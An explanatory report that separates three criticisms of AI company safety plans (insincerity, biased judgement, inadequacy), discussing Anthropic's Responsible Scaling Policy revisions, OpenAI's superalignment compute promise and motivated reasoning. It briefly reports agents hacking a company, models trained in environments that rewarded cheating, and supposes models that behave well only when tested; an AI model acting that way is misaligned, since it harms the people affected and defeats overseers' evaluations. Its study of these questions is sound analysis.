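# Insincere, Biased or Inadequate? Three Different Criticisms of AI Company Safety Plans

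## Three questions to ask of a safety plan

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, publish safety plans, documents on how they intend to keep those systems from causing catastrophic harm. A safety plan may contain rules on when the company will hold back a model, or a research strategy for unsolved problems. The hardest of those problems is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. The problem is most acute for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

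Critics object to AI companies' safety plans on three grounds. Some say that the companies do not believe what they publish. Some say that the companies do believe it, but that money, status and rivalry have biased their judgement. Others say that the plans would fail even if the companies carried them out in full, a criticism that does not question the companies' honesty or judgement. People often conflate these criticisms, and companies often answer one with a reply that fits another.

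### The exchange of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data), first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In the posts, which are reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that both companies were racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

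Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon within about a day. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that he called Coxon correct and said "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was "not clearly on track to" solve it.

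In the same statement, Hubinger vouched for his colleagues' sincerity and denied that they had an adequate plan. This doesn't support critics who think Anthropic fakes its concern, but it does support those who think Anthropic has no solution, since the admission comes from the person best placed to make it.

Hubinger's admission was limited. In the same thread, he added that he considers the risk from present models low, and that his worry is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). So he was denying adequacy for a future system, not for the models Anthropic sells today. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, took him to mean that Anthropic is not on a path to finding a plan, which is a stronger claim than "not clearly on track". Fortune (2026) correctly described him as confirming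 "some of" what Coxon had said, since he did not endorse the charge that Anthropic acts irresponsibly.

Stanciuc is more exact about Coxon's own position. Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure under which the researchers do it, but he did not call it fake. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, supports that reading. It reports that Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and found its efforts sincere, but came to think that no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses people across a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. So Coxon, who left, and the man who stayed both think that Anthropic's staff are sincere but that what the company has is not enough.

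Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later in a CNN interview, reported in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He added that Coxon, on leaving, had called Anthropic the most responsible player and was complaining about the speed of the whole industry. The posts in Hindustan Times don't contain that praise, and they include the sentence "Neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon may have said something warmer elsewhere, but based on the posts alone, Amodei's account is too favorable to Anthropic.

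Amodei also declined to give a single probability of disaster. In CBS News' *Full transcript of "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan," Sept. 13, 2026* (2026), he puts the risk as very low if developers build "in the right way" and very high if they don't. This need not conflict with Hubinger's 10%. To take invented numbers, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% on the right path and 40% on the wrong one, and the world has a 70% chance of taking the right path. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 40%, or 12.7%, which is above Hubinger's figure. Amodei's answer leaves open whether the measures Anthropic has written down amount to the right way. His call in the same week for the whole industry to slow down suggests that he does not think they are enough at the present pace.

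### What the companies have published

Anthropic's main plan is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Version 3.0 took effect in February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) is a shorter statement of principles, which include stacking several safeguards so that the failure of one is not a disaster. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is a long research paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. It concentrates on misuse, where a person uses the system to cause harm, and misalignment, where the system pursues something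 its developers did not intend.

The RSP and the Preparedness Framework consist largely of rules, so a critic can ask whether the company follows them. The other two documents consist largely of claims about what the dangers are and which lines of research might reduce them. A company can neglect a research strategy, but such strategies more often go wrong because their assumptions are false.

The difference also explains how Anthropic can have a published safety plan while its alignment lead says the company has no plan for superintelligence. A plan can require a certain safeguard for models above some level of capability without including a method for building it.

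### Sincerity, motivated reasoning and adequacy

A plan is sincere if its authors believe what they wrote and intend to do what they promised. This is different from believing that AI is dangerous, though the two are often confused. Axios reports that some critics say Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that after Coxon resigned, some AI enthusiasts similarly claimed his exit was part of a coordinated push for such regulation. Both charges concern the warnings about danger. Hubinger's post answers them directly, but it only indirectly answers someone who doubts that Anthropic intends to keep its own policy. An executive could be terrified of the technology and still publish a policy he has no intention of following, to placate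 regulators, or he could think the fears overblown and keep every promise.

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true, while experiencing it as honest judgement. Someone who reasons this way would pass a lie detector and says the same thing in private as in public. Coxon's description of Anthropic shows the kind of belief that invites this suspicion. Its staff understand the stakes, he wrote, but think that no one else will act responsibly, and so "must do it themselves, despite the risk". This belief is convenient for an employee of an AI company, since it lets her keep her job and her self-respect, but it could also be true. The belief alone doesn't show whether she holds it because of the arguments or because it is convenient, and Coxon did not claim to know. When he called the policy that follows from it a "hubristic gamble", he was judging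 the policy rather than the motives behind it.

An adequate plan is one that would prevent the harm if the company carried it out as written. Adequacy depends on the world as well as the plan, so a judgement of it is incomplete unless it specifies the harm, the systems and the conditions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* shows why the conditions matter. He thought OpenAI's statement of principles was strong given its assumptions, but he disputed those assumptions: that AI will remain a mere tool in human hands, that the economy will work much as it does now, and that progress will come without abrupt jumps. In his view, the approach has a fair chance if OpenAI's assumptions are right, but if they are wrong, it will fail even if everyone at OpenAI is honest and careful.

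Everyday language makes these criticisms harder to tell apart. Thezvi writes that until a plan deals with the competitive pressure to hand more and more authority to AI systems, "you do not have a serious plan". Calling a person's promise "not serious" usually means that they don't intend to keep it, but Thezvi is criticizing a gap in the plan's content, and warmly praises OpenAI's openness and clarity in the same review. A hurried reader could still quote the line as an accusation of bad faith.

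### How the answers combine

What a plan's authors believe, and why they believe it, does not determine whether the plan is adequate. Sincerity and motivated reasoning are not fully independent of each other, because a person who does not believe a claim cannot have talked herself into believing it. For a single author and a single claim, there are therefore three possibilities: she does not believe it, she believes it because she wants to, or she believes it on the merits. The plan may work or fail in each case, which makes six combinations. A few need examples because people often assume they cannot occur.

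A cynical author can produce a sound plan. A manager who needs a safety document before a parliamentary hearing, and doesn't care what it contains, might copy a procedure that a more careful rival has refined for years, without believing any of it. If his company follows the procedure, it will protect people as well as it does at the rival, because the tests and locks work the same way whoever wrote them down. There is good reason to fear that a company run by such people would not follow it, but that is a concern about the company's conduct rather than the plan's content.

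An author with nothing to gain can write a plan that fails. Suppose a retired engineer with no shares and no reputation at stake tests a safeguard on current models, finds that it works, and recommends it for their successors. If the successors can detect tests and behave well only during them, her plan will fail even though her reasoning was honest throughout and mostly competent.

Amodei has described a real failure in similar terms. Asked about an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, he told CNN that a model's behaviour comes from its training, as Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports. He said that developers who look back find that they had included, "by mistake", training environments that encouraged models to cheat and to hack. Amodei runs one of the companies concerned, so his account is not disinterested. He also thinks that a slower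 pace would give developers time to find and remove such environments, so haste, and whatever lay behind it, may have been part of the cause.

A self-interested belief can still be correct. OpenAI defends iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them, as a way of making later systems safer. Thezvi thinks the practice is "primarily a business case", at OpenAI as everywhere else. He also thinks the safety case supports it for now, and calls the agreement between the two "essentially a coincidence". If he is right, a critic could prove that commercial interest had shaped OpenAI's view without learning whether the policy was wise this year. That interest would start to matter when the business and safety cases diverged. On his account, iterative deployment is good only if the company uses it partly to find out when to stop. A company that earns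 money from each release has a reason to be slow to notice that it should.

The remaining failure, a biased author with a bad plan, is probably what most critics have in mind. This plan looks the same as the retired engineer's and contains the same mistaken inference. Finding the mistake shows that the plan would fail, but not why the author made the mistake.

An answer to one question can be evidence about the others, even though it doesn't logically settle them. The cynical manager will usually put less work into his document than someone who cares, and most documents produced that way are presumably worse.

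### Compliance

A fourth question is whether the company carries out its plan. Adequacy concerns only what would happen if the company followed the plan. Preventing the harm requires both an adequate plan and compliance with it.

Compliance is an imperfect test of sincerity. Broken promises are some evidence of bad faith, but a team that sincerely planned to test each model before release may still fail to do so if it loses two of its five testers in the month of the release, or if the tests take longer than anyone expected. Insincere people also sometimes keep promises because a law or an auditor forces them to.

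Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators is aimed mainly at this gap. He told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access, so that a third party could verify whether a company follows the safety practices it has committed to. He compared such an evaluator to a food inspector. The comparison is a good one, and it also shows a limit of the proposal, because an inspector who confirms that a kitchen keeps its meat at the temperature in the code has not checked whether that temperature is right. According to Mint, the evaluators would also help assess the alignment of models from early in training, which would tell them something about adequacy. Amodei agreed, in CBS News, that the arrangement is hardly enough, and said he supports federal regulation.

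Some complaints are too vague to classify as being about adequacy or compliance. According to Reporter.gr, Coxon said that compromises on safety are inevitable while the companies compete with one another and with rising Chinese firms. A company under that pressure might break its policy, which is a failure of compliance. It might instead weaken the policy and then follow it fully. Or the policy might have let the company relax a safeguard from the start if a rival was ahead. A company that does so is following its policy, so if harm results, the plan is at fault.

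### The people who write and the people who decide

So far, "the authors" has meant everyone at a company whose beliefs might matter. In practice, researchers and policy staff write much of a safety plan, and executives decide what to do when following it becomes expensive. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, an internal group of safety staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, has the final say on whether to deploy a model. The two groups can overlap. The Google DeepMind paper has about thirty authors, including Shane Legg, who co-founded the company.

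The division matters most for sincerity, which involves both believing claims and intending to keep promises. A researcher can believe every factual claim in a document she wrote, but she cannot, in the full sense, intend its promises, since she will not be the one to hold back a model that cost billions. Her honesty is therefore evidence that the claims are sincere, but not that the promises are. Hubinger is in this position when he says that Anthropic is trying its best. He is the best witness to his own beliefs, but he has to infer what the executives intend, though he is well placed to do so.

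A company's leaders may care as much as its staff, or more. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in the same exchange that more senior employees are generally more concerned, Axios reports. Coxon wrote that many executives choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express more fear in private. If so, their public statements understate what they believe. He also contrasted companies, saying that in his experience many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the stakes. An answer about "the labs" as a whole will miss such differences.

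Readers may also use a safety document in ways its writers did not intend. Thezvi worried about how readers inside and outside OpenAI would use its list of dangers, "even if the document's authors know better". A manager with a deadline may take a category such as misuse, which the writers may see as a rough sketch, for a complete checklist and decide that a danger missing from the checklist is not her concern.

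### An older form of the distinction

Sociologists studied much of this long before AI companies published safety plans. In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them, then keep those policies separate from daily work, which researchers call decoupling. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) distinguished two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't follow its own rule, as when a hospital prints a hand-washing rule and ignores it. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation does follow the rule, often using substantial resources, but the practice has little connection with its goal, as when a hospital strictly enforces hand-washing to stop an infection that travels through the air.

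In this report's terms, policy–practice decoupling is a failure of compliance and means–ends decoupling is a failure of adequacy. Bromley and Powell's scheme has no separate category for belief. They allow that an organisation may fail to practise a policy because it adopted the policy for show or because it lacks the capacity to carry it out. In an organisation with means–ends decoupling, the staff may be entirely devoted to the practice.

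Bromley and Powell also argued that means–ends decoupling becomes more common as outsiders demand more transparency and accountability. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether an organisation does what it wrote down, so it becomes harder to have a rule and ignore it. It is much harder to check whether the practice achieves its purpose, especially when the results are slow to appear or hard to measure. Safety plans for superintelligence are an extreme case, because nobody has yet built the system they would have to work on. The evaluators Amodei proposes could establish that Anthropic runs every test in its policy, but the company could still lack a plan for aligning the system that worries Hubinger, as he says it does.

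## The view that the companies do not mean what they publish

An outside evaluator can check whether a company ran the tests its safety plan requires, but not whether it will keep a promise that has not yet required any sacrifice. Some critics are sure that it won't, and they base this on how companies behave. A promise to stop if AI becomes too dangerous demands nothing while the danger is distant, and in the meantime it brings the company recruits, goodwill and a hearing from lawmakers. If the company withdraws the promise just as stopping starts to look like a sacrifice, these critics infer that it never meant to stop.

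Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, makes this complaint about Anthropic in comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay defending the company's withdrawal of a promise in its safety policy. He writes that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company as Ulysses was bound to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens, and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He rejects the defence that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy ("That's not how commitments work") and calls the withdrawal "a meaningful breaking of a promise".

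### Lying, indifference and divided companies

The clearest case of an insincere promise is a lie. An executive lies if he writes that his company will pause if its safeguards are not ready when he has already decided that it won't. Whether he lied depends on what he intended when he wrote the promise, so the company's later actions can't prove it directly.

He might instead not care whether the promise is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this attitude in his essay "On Bullshit", first published in 1986. He argued that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter cares only what his listeners think of him. Frankfurt's example is a Fourth of July orator who talks about the divine guidance of America's founders. The orator wants the crowd to think him a patriot, and isn't trying to mislead them about history. The cynical manager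 who copies a rival's procedure for a parliamentary hearing is doing much the same. His document may even be sound, so checking it for errors won't expose him. Better evidence would be that nobody at the company worked out what keeping the promise would require, or noticed when the company could no longer keep it.

The people who write a safety plan may also mean it when their company does not, because the executives who approved it never decided to accept what keeping it would require. No one has lied in that case, although those with the power to keep the promise do not intend to. Evidence of the company's intent would be found in its arrangements, such as a cash reserve, customer contracts that allow for delay, or a person with the authority to stop a training run.

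### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, organized its requirements into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities outpace safeguards, according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The October 2024 version kept what Anthropic called its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

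Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the more demanding safeguards it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In an appendix, it makes a narrower promise to delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and it can't match their safety. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know whether these conditions hold. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still has an appendix on competitors.

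In its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic said it made the change partly because its test results were ambiguous. Its models know enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that they pose a low risk of helping someone build a weapon, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic added that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that it might be impossible for any company to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

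According to the policy itself, if a careful developer stops while others go on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

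The difficulty of building the safeguards is a weaker reason for dropping the pledge than it seems. A company that promised not to train models without a safeguard can keep its word by not training them, even if nobody can build the safeguard. The difficulty explains why keeping the pledge would have been a large sacrifice, but only the argument about rivals explains why Anthropic should not have made it. That argument was not new. In 2023 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed policies of this kind and suggested an escape clause for the same situation. The clause would let a company continue if others did, provided it told its staff, its board and governments that its work was no longer safe.

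Holden Karnofsky recounts this history in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the essay Habryka was commenting on. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal for him, and that the new version corrects design flaws rather than responding to recent news.

Karnofsky also acknowledges that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed thieves, and he saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing, potentially for years, or doing something equally drastic. So Anthropic withdrew the pledge not long before it might have had to honour it, as the argument from conduct predicts. Karnofsky adds that he does not believe such a policy would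 make any leading AI company slow down much unilaterally. This supports the suspicion that Anthropic was never committed to the pledge, though it is not an admission of lying.

Other facts fit the charge less well. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the RSP. Staff in many departments had to build the filters into products and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked. However, Anthropic describes this burden as reasonable, so accepting it doesn't show that the company would also accept years of delay.

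Anthropic also points out that it could have kept the pledge and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that they were easy to comply with. A company that cared only about appearances would have been tempted to do that, since few outsiders read the definitions. Withdrawing the pledge openly led to headlines about a broken promise. NDTV reported the withdrawal alongside a deadline from the US defence secretary, who wanted unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so the deadline could have affected the timing but hardly the decision to rewrite the policy.

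GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse. If it is right about the constraints, version 3.0 is more sincere than the version it replaced. The preceding year raises more doubt about Anthropic's sincerity. From February 2025, a man working full-time on the policy was arguing against its central pledge, and Anthropic published two further versions that kept the pledge. Its leaders may still have meant the pledge while they considered his case, but readers of the policy had no way to know that it was in doubt.

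### What employees told outsiders

Habryka's comments include an old exchange in which Evan Hubinger told a doubter that the RSP made clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that he had been describing the text as it was at the time, and that whether Anthropic might change it was a separate matter. Habryka compared this to a website that tells a worried user its privacy policy forbids sharing her messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The website's statement was accurate when it was made, but she has good reason to feel cheated.

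The comparison shows how a promise can mislead people even when nobody lies. When a company publishes a policy it can revise, it is stating what it intends now. Employees who urge outsiders to rely on that policy are promising more than the company has committed to in the text. Karnofsky largely accepts this, writing that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

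Habryka's testimony also suggests that the employees believed what they told him, though they sound overconfident. They said Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. When he objected that no company could withstand such hackers, many told him he must be bad at thinking about cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", its name for aligning superintelligence, led by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. In May 2024 both men resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune, citing people familiar with the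 team, reported the same month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and never came close to providing the 20%.

The promise was vaguer than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the team's share would have been 2% of the new total. It also set no schedule, so OpenAI could have given the team little in the first year and most in the fourth. After ten months, OpenAI could still argue that it had not yet broken the promise, but that defence became hard to sustain once it had dissolved the team.

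In one respect this case is worse for OpenAI than the RSP is for Anthropic, because OpenAI could have kept its promise without stopping training while rivals went on. The scramble for chips was also well under way when OpenAI made the promise, so it can't have been completely surprised by what keeping it would require. It is less clear who didn't mean the promise. Leike's resignation suggests that he did. Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, and his team may have lost influence as a result. Based on the public facts, it could be that the team's leaders meant the promise but the company never budgeted for it, or that executives meant it in July but no longer cared to keep it by December.

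### Samin's case against Anthropic

Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, argued before version 3.0 appeared that Anthropic is untrustworthy and that its staff should demand answers from its leaders. According to Samin, Amodei gave early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capability. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as ahead of its peers. Samin also says that Anthropic claimed to support regulation while lobbying to weaken SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to write and follow safety plans. He adds that it had some departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it or disclose the agreements. When these became public in 2024, a co-founder said that some had been unclear about disclosure. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, replied that his explicitly forbade it.

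These claims differ in strength. The investors may have misunderstood Amodei, and Samin relies on unnamed sources for part of his account of the lobbying. The dispute over the severance agreements comes closest to showing a false statement, but it bears on Anthropic's candour in general and only indirectly on whether the company meant its safety plan.

Samin's complaints about the RSP are easier to check. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below. Samin says it dropped this promise in October 2024 without announcing it. Anthropic's changelog supports him, since the October entry does not mention the change and the March 2025 entry does. In May 2025, about a week before it released the first model to need ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated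 insiders. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from the same month, made a similar complaint. Anthropic had therefore sometimes taken the quieter approach that it says it rejected in version 3.0.

Samin's best argument is that Anthropic's leaders have consistently moved away from caution, whereas if they were simply learning, they would sometimes move towards it. The changelog is less one-sided, since Anthropic added a threshold for models that speed up AI research in October 2024 and another for help to state weapons programmes in March 2025. A company that made an unusually ambitious promise and then faced a more intense race would also tend to retreat, even if it was learning honestly. But Anthropic retreated from its pledge to pause, and that retreat matters more than the additions.

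### The suspicion that the warnings are the pretence

Other critics think the companies' warnings are insincere. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports several versions of this suspicion. One is that the companies exaggerate danger to raise their valuations, a charge that is especially relevant now because both are preparing to sell shares to the public. Experts told the AP that the companies also appear to want to set the terms of their own safety rules, which critics call regulatory capture. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the warnings distract from present harms such as the military use of AI to kill people. President Trump calls talk of risks to humanity a hoax designed to help China. Anthropic replied that it has called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent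 pause in training. The blogger Scott Alexander has also argued against such theories.

Shoker's objection applies even if the companies are sincere, because a sincere warning can crowd out other concerns just as well as an insincere one. Regulatory capture also requires less deceit than people often assume. Karnofsky observes that governments find it much easier to require what AI developers already do, so a company that fears AI and a company that wants to burden its rivals might ask for the same rules, modelled on their own practice. Some critics say that Anthropic wants regulation, while Samin says that Anthropic fights it. Both could be right, since a company can favour mild rules and oppose strict ones.

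The charge of hype does require pretence, and it conflicts with the usual charge that the safety plans are a façade. Critics who call the plans a façade suppose that executives privately think AI is more dangerous than their reassuring policies imply, while critics who call the warnings hype suppose that executives privately think it is less dangerous than they say. The same executive can't believe both, so evidence for one accusation is usually evidence against the other. Both could be true of different people at a company. Both could also be nearly true of a speaker who is indifferent to the truth in Frankfurt's sense, and who alarms the United Nations and reassures customers without a settled view of his own.

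### What a dropped pledge can show

A company may drop a pledge because it never meant it, because it changed its mind, or because it meant it but gave way under pressure. How much the drop should raise suspicion of insincerity depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that an insincere company would drop the pledge divided by the probability that a sincere one would. If those probabilities are 90% and 60%, the ratio is 1.5, and an observer who began with a 30% suspicion of insincerity should raise it only to about 39%. If the probability for a sincere company were 10% instead, the ratio would be 9, and the same observer should raise it to about 79%.

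The disagreement is therefore largely about how often honest companies abandon promises like this one. Habryka's own argument suggests that they often do. He had long said that Anthropic's commitment to withstand state-backed hackers was unachievable, and that Anthropic would change it before it fell due. If it was unachievable, almost any company would have dropped it, sincere or not, so dropping it is better evidence about Anthropic's judgement in 2023 than about its honesty.

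Records from the time of the promise would be better evidence. Samin notes that the 2023 policy committed Anthropic to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and that this commitment later disappeared. Anthropic probably never decided to keep the pledge if it never drew up a financial plan for a pause, but if it drew one up and abandoned it as its spending grew, it more likely intended to keep the pledge and later gave in to pressure.

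Someone who has changed his mind about a pledge should have reasons that he would also apply to companies he has no stake in, and he should think the pledge was a mistake even if keeping it required no sacrifice. Karnofsky partly fits this description. His earlier writing on such policies discussed escape clauses, and he wants other companies to adopt policies like the new one. But he was not at Anthropic when it made the pledge, so his consistency is weak evidence about the people who were. He says that his colleagues explain the change differently depending on what they thought the policy was for, and that he believes both his own account and the company's are honest.

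A company that gave way to pressure would still think the old standard was right and would return to it if the pressure eased. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, and its promise to delay if its competitors can show that their models are safe, suggest that it is such a company. Watching what it does when rivals slow down would test this.

Anthropic's conduct since February is some further evidence. Version 3.0 replaced hard commitments with public goals that the company grades itself. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic completed one of these goals, an automated system for finding ways around its own weapons filters, almost three months early. This is only slight evidence against indifference, because the goal did not conflict with selling models.

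*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the pause, lists developers' willingness to hold a model back among the things that determine how dangerous AI will be. The pause probably did conflict with selling the models, so it is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic dropped its pledge because it would never hold back a product. It fits better with Karnofsky's position that stopping alone might sometimes be right but that the company should not promise it in advance. But the 2023 pledge would have required Anthropic to stop training more powerful models, and a pause in general release does not by itself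 do that.

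## The view that honest people are led to convenient conclusions

Jacob Coxon thought that competition affected how his colleagues at Anthropic reasoned, as well as how much risk a company would accept. He told Axios that it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help justify pushing ahead. He did not accuse his colleagues of pretending. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not think it was currently cutting corners on safety. Amodei therefore had some basis for saying that Coxon had praised the company.

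If Anthropic's staff overrate the danger from OpenAI and China, they will honestly conclude that Anthropic should stay ahead. A critic who thinks this has happened has to explain why intelligent people, many of whom worry about AI, hold beliefs that suit their employer. The job might change what they believe, or the company might mostly attract people who already believed it.

### How a wish affects reasoning

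The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where she wants a particular answer. People often have both. In Kunda's account, a person with a directional goal tries to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and draws the conclusion she wants only if she succeeds. This feels like ordinary thinking, so she doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she might have justified the opposite conclusion if she had wanted to.

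Wanting a conclusion to be true can influence even the question a person asks. Kunda suggested that someone with such a wish asks whether the conclusion is true, then looks for instances that fit it, as people do with most hypotheses. A safety researcher who hopes that a model is ready for release might ask whether its safeguards are good enough, and remember the attacks they stopped. If she asked instead how a thief would get around them, she would remember different evidence.

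Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on how someone sets up the question. In 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that would all have to happen for power-seeking AI to cause a catastrophe, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead listed things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive, and put the risk above 90%. If each list had six items and a reader gave every item a 60% chance, the first list would imply a 4.7% chance of disaster and the second a 95.3% chance. Neither man necessarily chose his approach because he liked the answer, and a careful reader can try both. But a reader who tries only the approach she prefers can reach a confident conclusion without making a mistake in any single step.

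What people want to believe also affects which evidence they find. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe that they will do well academically may recall their successes more readily than their failures, and invent theories about why their personality suits them to study. An employee of an AI company might similarly recall times when its safety team won an argument, and develop a theory about why the world needs a careful company at the frontier.

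When unwelcome evidence does turn up, she may hold it to a stricter standard. In one of Kunda's own experiments, women who drank a lot of coffee were harder to convince than women who drank little that caffeine endangered women's health. Applying a stricter standard to unwelcome evidence can do a lot of damage even when each decision is defensible. Suppose that a safety test catches an unsafe model 70% of the time. Tests sometimes break, so a team that hopes to release the model reruns the test once if the model fails, but accepts a pass at once. The team now rejects an unsafe model only if it fails twice, which happens 49% of the time if the runs are independent. Rerunning a suspicious test is good practice, but it is a mistake to be suspicious only of failures.

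People can also stop thinking at a convenient moment. Someone who goes back and forth between arguments for and against a release, and stops when she feels comfortable, will tend to finish on the side she prefers, even if she judges each argument fairly.

These effects can be small individually and still add up. Suppose that the evidence leaves a claim at even odds, and that a researcher's wish tilts the odds by 15% at each of five points: the question she asks, the evidence she looks for, the standard she applies, what she later remembers and which colleagues she trusts. If all five tilts favour the same conclusion, the odds become about 2 to 1, and she is 67% confident in a claim that warrants only 50% confidence. These figures are invented, and in practice some of the tilts would probably cancel out.

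Kunda argued that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and that they often accept unpleasant conclusions when the evidence is strong. A wish should therefore have most influence where evidence is weak or ambiguous. An engineer who wants to believe her bridge is safe will struggle to do so once it cracks, but nothing comparable can yet happen to correct someone who wants to believe that a method will align superintelligence. Expertise may not help much. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how people's commitments affect their reading of evidence, notes that expert scientists are sometimes prone to motivated reasoning too, even in slow and deliberate analysis.

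### Companies that hire people who already agree

A company can also end up with convenient beliefs through selection, without any bias in how its employees reason. Suppose ten researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 18 and 24%, a mean of 10%. An AI company offers all ten a job, and only the three who put the risk at 5% or less accept. The mean estimate inside the company is then 2.3%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

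The three who join may be right, but their agreement is weak evidence that the risk is low, because the company would have ended up with staff who believed this whether or not it was true. The three will meet clever colleagues every day who share their view, and could easily mistake that for independent confirmation.

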